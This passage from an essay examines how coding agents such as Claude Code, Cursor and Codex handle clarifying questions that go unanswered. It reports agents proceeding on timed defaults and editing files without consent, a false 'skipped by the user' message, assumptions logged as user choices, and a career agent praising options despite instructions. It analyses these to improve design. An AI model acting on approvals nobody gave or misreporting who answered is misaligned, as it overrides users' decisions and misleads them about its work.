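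On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 in Claude Code's public tracker. Nocode.tech counted 384 thumbs-up on the issue. On 3 July, Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default", according to the release note. Users can switch on a timeout.

Some people still encountered the timer after that, presumably because they hadn't updated. timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (9 July 2026) describes pausing three times to think about a question, and each time finding that Claude had already picked an answer and started work. A timer can't distinguish someone who is thinking from someone who has left, and it is most likely to run out on the hardest questions, because people take longest over those.

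Thariq Shihipar, who maintains the question tool at Anthropic, explained the change on the discussion site Hacker News later in July. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and feedback from inside Anthropic on the timer had been good. Shihipar apologized and wrote that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. Shihipar added that the tool was never meant as a safety gate but had "evolved in that direction for some users".

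The original complaint was reasonable. One user replied to Thariq that they had left Claude working on a project they expected to take hours, and came back to find it waiting for an answer to a question it had asked near the start. The positive feedback from Anthropic's staff is less persuasive, because they probably run more long, unsupervised jobs than most customers do.

*I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) describes the setting that replaced the fixed timer. Users can have Claude Code continue without an answer after 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, or have it wait indefinitely. Claude Code reads the setting only from a user's personal settings, so a project's files can't switch it on for everyone who opens the project.

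Accounts differ on what happens when the time to answer runs out. According to Tsukuboshi, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the form at that moment. But nocode.tech quotes a message from the July version that tells the model that the user may be away and that it should use its "best judgment". If Tsukuboshi is right, a recommended option at the top of the list becomes the answer when the cursor is on it, whereas by nocode.tech's account the model decides again.

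### A skip that nobody pressed

The model in Claude Code at least received a message that nobody had replied, whereas Cursor's agent received a false report that somebody had. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a 2026 post on Cursor's forum, the user DevinBaillie described questions that closed by themselves and sent the agent the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". Pressing Skip sent the same message, so the agent couldn't tell whether the user was away or had chosen to skip.

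DevinBaillie left questions open in eight tests, and each test ended with the skip message, after times ranging from 18 minutes to over three hours. An earlier question had lasted only 44 seconds. At least once, the agent received the message while DevinBaillie was filling in the answers. Another user woke a sleeping computer and found the questions still on screen, but the agent had already proceeded "with defaults" and changed the files.

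Cursor's staff traced this to dropped connections, not a deliberate timeout. When the connection to the server failed, the software closed the question with an empty result, which it then converted into the skip message.

In June, a staff member told the user who wrote a second post, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, that Cursor had removed the automatic skip. The user then tested an untouched form, a half-typed answer, and an option selected but not submitted, and the agent received the skip message in all three cases.

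Staff later announced that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting for an answer and the question stays open if the connection drops. DevinBaillie had asked for a separate message for timeouts, but Cursor decided this was unnecessary because the false skip could no longer occur. A separate message would still have been a sensible precaution, since staff had also thought the problem was fixed in June.

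In August, *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* reported that Cursor seemed to freeze, and staff explained that the loading indicator stops while the agent waits for an answer. A clearer display would help. Since July, Anthropic's list of running sessions has shown a blocked session's question first, along with how long the session has been waiting.

### Codex's rules for unanswered questions

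If the user doesn't answer, Codex in plan mode takes the recommended option and records it as an assumption. OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt* applies this rule only to preferences and has no equivalent rule for missing facts.

The rule fits awkwardly with the rest of the instructions. Under an OpenAI draft, the model had to treat a choice between trade-offs as "high-impact" unless the user had indicated otherwise, yet it could settle that choice without an answer. Plan mode limits the damage because the agent can't edit the project until the user moves on from planning. The model should also finish the plan only when the remaining unknowns are minor and listed as assumptions. If the shop owner reads that list, they can see "Assumed: the new total is $46.20" before any code changes.

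In "Execute" mode, Codex asks no questions and treats a suggestion as accepted if the user doesn't react. In the same instructions, OpenAI tells the model that "The user is right here with you", but also tells it to work independently on long tasks. If the user is watching, their silence is some evidence that they don't object, but it is no evidence if they are asleep.

Either rule may since have been changed or dropped. OpenAI kept the plan-mode rule in the prompt's next revision, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Plan mode prompt*, revised the prompt again on 30 January. Plan mode still existed in September, but it is less clear that Execute mode did. Execute mode began as one of several experimental modes that were off by default, according to OpenAI's *Add collaboration modes test prompts*, and Vaughan's account of a September change to the mode instructions mentions only Default and Plan.

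Codex also added an optional time limit for questions. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, explains that the application may resolve a question once its limit passes. Users were seeing a limit of 60 seconds. The model sets this limit when it writes the question, so the agent can decide how long the person has to answer. On 31 July, a request for a setting to turn the timer off was still open.

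In September, OpenAI gave Codex a way to ask questions without stopping work. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026), the agent waits for an answer only if its next step depends on it. Otherwise, it continues with other tasks and receives the answer later. A new question shows a countdown that stops when the person opens it or starts typing, which prevents one of the worst problems in Cursor. OpenAI was still improving these questions on 29 October, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

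An agent can avoid much of the choice between stalling and guessing by doing the work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it has twelve failing tests and its question is about the order total, it can leave that one open and fix the other eleven. But it must recognize which work depends on the answer. If it adds a ten percent charge to the invoice template while it waits, it has assumed an answer to the question it asked.

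### When silence can count as agreement

People sometimes agree by saying nothing. If someone writes "I'll book the nine o'clock train unless you object by noon", and a colleague reads this and doesn't object, it is fair to book the train at noon, because the colleague saw the proposal, knew what silence would mean and had time to object.

Timed defaults often don't meet these conditions. Claude Code didn't show its countdown for the first 40 seconds, Cursor's users didn't know that questions could expire, and an agent in Execute mode may report an assumption only after acting on it.

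Someone who has chosen a five-minute timeout, by contrast, has told the agent what to do if they don't reply. Another user who replied to Thariq does this in words, telling Claude that they are going to make dinner and what to work on for the next two hours. But such instructions only let the agent use its judgement on ordinary choices. The user hasn't agreed that the total is $46.20, let alone that the agent may delete customer records.

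Permission prompts are simpler than clarifying questions because "no" is nearly always a safe reply. In November, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise wait for permission, then continue with the rest of its work. Clarifying questions have no such reply, so the right policy depends on what the agent would do next.

### Steps the agent can undo, and steps it can't

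If a step is easy to reverse, the agent should usually take the recommended option and record it. Suppose a stalled job costs the owner an hour, and the agent's recommendations are right 66% of the time, as in the earlier example. Continuing is better on average if a wrong answer would waste less than about three hours. A wrong choice of one number in a test would waste much less than that.

An edit becomes harder to reverse as the agent builds on it, though. By morning, the $46.20 might be in the invoice template, the sales report and forty other tests. The agent can limit the rework by saving the uncertain edit as a separate change and leaving the work that depends on it until last.

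If a step can't be undone, the agent should wait for an answer, but it can prepare almost everything in the meantime. Before a database migration, which moves live data into a new structure, it can write the script and test it on a copy. Before a deletion, it can list the files it would remove. When the owner returns, only one decision remains, and a night of work hasn't been lost.

Choosing the most cautious option works well when one choice clearly leaves things as they were, such as keeping an old file or saving an email as a draft. Leaving the order test failing also has the advantage of showing everyone that the total is unresolved.

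Mercer suggests a stricter rule, under which the agent may choose the narrowest option in read-only research but must stop before writing anything, sending messages or making purchases. That seems right for messages and purchases. But stopping before edits to files whose earlier versions are saved would bring back the overnight stalls that led Anthropic to add its timer.

There is little reason to let the agent make a new decision on its own unless it has learned something since it asked. If it finds the colleague's note at midnight and the note covers the service charge, it should use the note and cite it.

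### Recording who answered

A useful record of the $42 question might read: "Order total: assumed $46.20. Asked at 18:10, no reply by 18:15, so the timer applied the recommended option. Affects the order test and the invoice template." The entry "User selected $46.20" would be false. An agent summarizing a long conversation can easily lose this distinction by shortening "assumed $46.20, no reply" to "the total is $46.20".

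The makers have started to guard against such mix-ups. Since 8 July, Anthropic has stated in its notices about background tasks that no human input has occurred, so that Claude doesn't act on approvals that nobody gave. Since 9 November, Claude Code has refused answers that carry the undocumented timeout field when they come from another program that is running it. In cloud sessions of Anthropic's Cowork, an add-on script can no longer replace a person's answer. OpenAI lets outside content join a Codex conversation but doesn't count it as the user's authorization.

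The agent also needs to know why an answer is blank. Codex asks people to confirm before they submit a form with unanswered questions, according to *Agent IDE*, so a blank there is deliberate. A deliberate skip probably means "you decide", which gives the agent some reason to continue. A blank caused by a lost connection isn't a choice, so the agent should receive it as an error. OpenClaw does something similar when it runs Codex. If a question overruns its time limit by more than 30 seconds, the model gets a failed response.

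The question should also stay open after the agent has moved on. In both Cursor threads, people filled in forms after the agent had already continued without their answers, and those answers had no effect. If the owner types $42 at eight the next morning, the agent should accept the answer, find everything it based on $46.20 and redo it.

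## Ways of asking that keep the saving and weaken the pull

An agent that waits for an answer can still get a wrong one if the person accepts a bad default. Designers can make this less likely by removing the recommendation, explaining it, delaying it, or asking people to justify accepting it. All of these take people more time than pressing Enter, and some take longer than answering a neutral question.

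### Neutral options with a benefit and a drawback

The simplest change is to leave out the "(Recommended)" label and give one benefit and one drawback for each option. This removes the agent's endorsement, which Jachimowicz and colleagues linked to larger default effects, but still helps the person compare the options.

Neutral lists seem to help people whose preferences are unusual. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviews 61 studies. In one, about retirement savings, 12.1% of people chose a socially responsible fund when no fund was preselected, compared with 6.5% when the form preselected a general fund and 4.4% when it preselected a fund suited to their age. In a similar experiment, 60% of people kept a default that matched their age, while 42% kept a general one. An agent tailors its recommendation to the project, so people may follow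 it more often than most defaults.

A neutral list requires the person answering to know more, though. Lemken notes that a default can serve people better than an active choice when the decision is complex and they aren't experts. Someone building a first website may not understand the drawbacks of two databases, even if the agent describes both evenly.

Making a model describe options evenly is also hard. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027, online September 2026), Nepal, Soh and colleagues studied conversations between young adults and a career-reflection agent built on GPT-4o. In the larger of two studies, the agent was instructed to limit replies to two sentences, and 72% of its replies did. It was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages.

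GPT-4o is an old model, but the result suggests giving models rules that a program can check. "Give every option one benefit and one drawback" is easier to check than "be neutral", although a model could follow it and still pair a large benefit with a trivial drawback.

Shuffling the options would stop the agent's preferred option from always coming first. The top option would still have a small advantage, but over many questions each answer would get it equally often. Shuffling helps much less if the recommended option is still labelled as recommended, and a changing layout may annoy people who answer many questions.

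Letting people type their own answer adds almost no work, because those who don't need the option can ignore it. The option also helped DeepSeek recover more hidden requirements in OR-Clarify. Agents should also accept "not sure" as an answer. When the career agent asked people to decide something, 15% of the replies combined the options or didn't settle on one.

### Giving the reason for a recommendation

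An agent that recommends an answer can add a sentence explaining why. This takes little time to read, but it may not help people notice when the recommendation is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers used an AI's suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a label alone, with written reasoning, or with highlighted text. When shown only a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online workers 76%. People who saw no suggestion did better on the same questions.

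A reason is more useful if the person can check it. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught most figures from the wrong year but missed most figures that broke a rule in the instructions. If the agent writes "The total is exactly ten percent higher, and your notes from last week mention a ten percent charge", the shop owner can open the notes, whereas "This is the best option for your project" gives the owner nothing to check.

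### Asking the person for a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) found, in a university data science course, that people become more selective when they have to explain why they accept a suggestion. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each, four designed to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed ones offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

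One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| Measure | Accept or reject only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time of the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

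Students who wrote reasons accepted suggestions with each of the four kinds of flaw less often. They accepted sound suggestions slightly more often, though that rise could be due to chance, so they weren't just rejecting more of everything.

Extra clicks didn't have the same effect. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did, about the same as the 31% who accepted everything one suggestion at a time. So a second "Are you sure?" button probably wouldn't make a shop owner think harder about $46.20.

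Many students gave thin reasons, such as "worth adding", or repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. Only 14 of the students who rejected the theory mentioned a possible factual error, while 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant. The experiment also can't separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision. Some students may have taken the request for a reason as a hint that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than in normal use, so the acceptance rates don't show how often people accept flawed suggestions in practice.

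Written reasons take too long for most clarifying questions. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion. Suppose an agent's default works the same way, so that accepting it takes 27 seconds instead of five, rejecting it takes 57 instead of 35, and people accept 41% of wrong defaults. With the other values from the earlier calculation, requiring a written reason is never the best choice, because a neutral question takes only 30 seconds and prevents more mistakes. A written reason makes more sense when someone approves a finished plan, since no neutral question can replace that step.

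### Saying that the default is a guess

An agent can also admit that its default is a guess, but research on nudges gives little reason to think that disclosure alone weakens a default. Researchers usually test disclosure by adding a message that tells people about the nudge. In the studies Lemken reviewed, defaults worked about as well when people knew about them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, a meta-analysis of 117 results from 23 publications, found that disclosure made nudges more effective at changing behaviour.

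A similar meta-analysis, with Maniadis as corresponding author, found no difference, but it included only two field studies. The two analyses cover much the same research, so they aren't independent evidence. *Transparency and nudging* questions these studies' methods and the common conclusion that disclosure makes no difference.

These results suggest that a government can be open about its defaults without making them useless. They also give designers less reason to hope that openness will make people resist a wrong default. But the messages in these studies told people about an attempt to influence them, whereas an agent would tell them that its answer might be wrong, which is a better reason to check it.

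A general warning probably isn't enough. All the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and many still accepted every suggestion. A specific admission, such as "I found no record of a new charge", takes no longer to read and gives the shop owner an idea of what to check.

### Answering before seeing the default

If the agent hides its recommendation until the person has answered, the recommendation can't anchor that first answer. Survey interviewers do something similar in reactive dependent interviewing, where they ask a question before mentioning the answer the respondent gave last year.

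Withholding the default answer at first may weaken its pull, but the evidence is mostly indirect. According to Tao and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people judged AI suggestions more critically when the suggestions came after a delay or only on request. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered first and then saw an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, which came from 27 people, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This suggests that a firm first answer offers some protection, but the analysis was exploratory, and confident people might resist advice even if they see it before answering.

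People also tend to discount advice that is far from their own first judgement, according to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). This protects a shop owner who correctly typed $42, but not one who typed it by mistake. The paper also cites a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it.

Other results suggest the order matters less than one might hope. In the basket game that Cherep and colleagues gave to language models, human players followed a suggestion almost as often when it came after they had chosen as when it came first. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because some people who saw the suggestion first would have picked that basket anyway. The specialists in the tumour study also made their own estimates first, and the AI's estimates still swayed them.

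Having the person answer first gives up the saving from a default, because they do all the work of a neutral question even when the agent is right. In return, the agent can catch some of their mistakes. But if the person is more reliable than the agent, its objections will cast doubt on correct answers more often than on wrong ones. Suppose the shop owner is right 96% of the time, the agent is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a question with two options, they will disagree about 13 times in 100, and the owner will be right in nearly ten of those cases. The agent should therefore object only when it has evidence, such as a line in the price list, and should show the owner that evidence.

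The answers people give before they see the agent's recommendation would also give developers data that their ordinary logs lack. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses such first answers to measure how often people switch to an AI's answer and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. A company could measure both by hiding its agent's recommendation at first in a small, random share of questions.

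### Acting first and showing the choices

An agent can finish the work without asking first, then show the person how other choices would have changed the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent how much aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the agent's work but doesn't know that residency affects the price, and has to pay a surcharge at the door. An agent that showed the prices for both residents and visitors would have revealed the problem without interrupting the teacher.

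To test this idea, the researchers recruited 48 novice analysts who knew some statistics. Each read AI-generated answers to two research questions, including whether having children affects how often people have affairs. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses with different results. Participants saw only the lowest or highest result for one question, and three or all nine results for the other. They gave their own estimates before and after seeing the results.

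People who saw several analyses were less influenced by extreme results, with a weight of advice about 0.28 lower for an extreme result. They also spent 138 seconds longer reading and rated the material 0.67 points more demanding on a nine-point scale. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought at most a small further benefit.

Few people thought of alternatives without help. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or statistical model to change. This supports showing alternatives, because people can't easily object to an assumption if they don't know what else was possible. But the single analysis was always an extreme one, so the experiment probably overstates how much a typical single result would mislead people. Two participants wanted the agent to mark its preferred analysis, which would bring back the recommendation.

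An agent can also show its choices while it is still working. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made that the user's instructions left open. It also suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without.

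| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, out of 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |

Sidecar helped people notice what they had left out of their own instructions, and six of them spotted unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. However, a designer without a coding background wanted to know about spacing and fonts, not the agent's choice of algorithm. A tool that shows choices, like an agent that asks questions, must therefore work out which choices the person cares about. The study was small, and the ratings came from people who knew when they were using the new tool.

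Neither study compared showing the choices with asking about them first. The extra 138 seconds in the first study would be enough for four or five neutral questions, at the 30 seconds per question assumed earlier. Showing alternatives therefore seems most useful when the agent can cover more than about five choices at once, or when people need to see the results before they can choose.

This approach also requires results that are cheap to produce and easy to discard. A coding agent can prepare both fixes for the $42 test and let the owner pick one in the morning, but an agent booking travel shouldn't buy two sets of tickets.

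### Leaving the choice with the person

Some choices have no obvious default because people want different things. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models ratings from two users who had to agree on one of five options. In one example, one user rated option C 1 out of 10 and the other rated it 9, while both rated option D 4. Option C has the higher total, but option D avoids leaving one user very unhappy.

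When nobody specified who should settle such conflicts, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the prompt told them to leave the trade-off to the users, they did so in all but one of 3,600 replies. In nearly all of those, they explained which option each approach would favour and asked how to proceed. They were still useful with this instruction, because when both users had the same favourite, they recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases.

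These scripted prompts show that a simple instruction can stop a model from deciding for its users. They involved no human participants, so they don't show whether people make better choices this way.

The study also gives a reason to distrust some recommendations. When Du repeated an identical prompt, the models changed their choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. A developer could have the agent answer its own question several times and label an option as recommended only if the answers agree, though agreement wouldn't prove that the recommendation is right.

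An agent that leaves a choice open must also accept that the person may not be ready to make it. Nepal and colleagues studied a career agent from a randomized trial in which some people talked to the agent and others answered nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger study, those who talked to the agent ended with slightly more doubt about their career plans. Among 107 of them, people whom the agent asked to decide more often tended to have more doubt (standardized association of 0.25).

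When people avoided a decision, the agent almost always asked again. Just over half then made a choice, but their wording scored 3.8 out of 5 for firmness, compared with about 4.3 for other decisions. In 45% of its requests for a decision, the agent included praise or reassurance, which could make one option look better.

The repeated requests may not have caused the doubt. Indecisive people would get more of these requests and would probably also have more doubt at the end, although the researchers accounted for how much doubt people started with. The link between requests and doubt was the only one of 32 associations that remained clear after the researchers corrected for running so many tests, and they found no such link a month later.

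Still, their advice to designers is sensible. An agent should ask for a decision once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and avoid praising an option in the message that asks the person to choose. When a coding agent can't continue without an answer, it can leave that part of the work unfinished and say so.

### The $42 question in three designs

The following questions are about the same failing test, and the agent still leans towards $46.20.

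- **An admitted guess with a reason:** "The test expects $42, but the code gives $46.20. That is exactly ten percent more, which looks like a new charge, but I found no record of one. Most likely: $46.20, and I update the test. Other choices: $42, and I fix the code; a different total; not sure."
- **Neutral options:** "Which total is right? $42 matches the test, but if there is a new charge, the shop will lose $4.20 on this order. $46.20 matches the code, but if there is no charge, the customer will overpay by $4.20. You can also enter a different total or choose 'not sure'."
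- **The owner's answer first:** "What should a customer pay for the items in this order? Please check the price list." The agent shows the items but neither total. If the owner's answer conflicts with a record in the project, the agent then shows that record.

The neutral version gives the consequence of a mistake instead of a benefit and a drawback, because convenience doesn't make a correct total better or worse. If the agent were asking how to write the test, it could give both, saying that a fixed number is quick to add but needs updating when the tax rate changes.

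The best design depends on how much harm a wrong total would do. Suppose the agent's guesses are right 66% of the time when it asks, the neutral question gets a wrong answer 4% of the time, and the other values are the same as in the earlier calculation. Checking the price list takes 90 seconds and leaves a 1% chance of a mistake.

With these made-up values, the admitted guess takes the least time on average if a mistake would waste between about one and three minutes. The neutral question is best between about three and 33 minutes, and above that the owner should check the price list. The admitted guess would therefore suit a prototype that nobody uses yet, and the neutral question would suit a shop still in development, where a wrong total might take a quarter of an hour to fix. For a live shop that is about to send invoices, the agent should ask the owner for the total before suggesting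 one.

The admitted guess would be useful more often if its wording made people more careful. If people accepted only 20% of wrong guesses instead of 40%, and still answered just as quickly, the admitted guess would be the best choice when a mistake wastes up to about ten minutes. Developers could test the wording by randomly showing some people "Most likely" with the reason and others "(Recommended)" without one.
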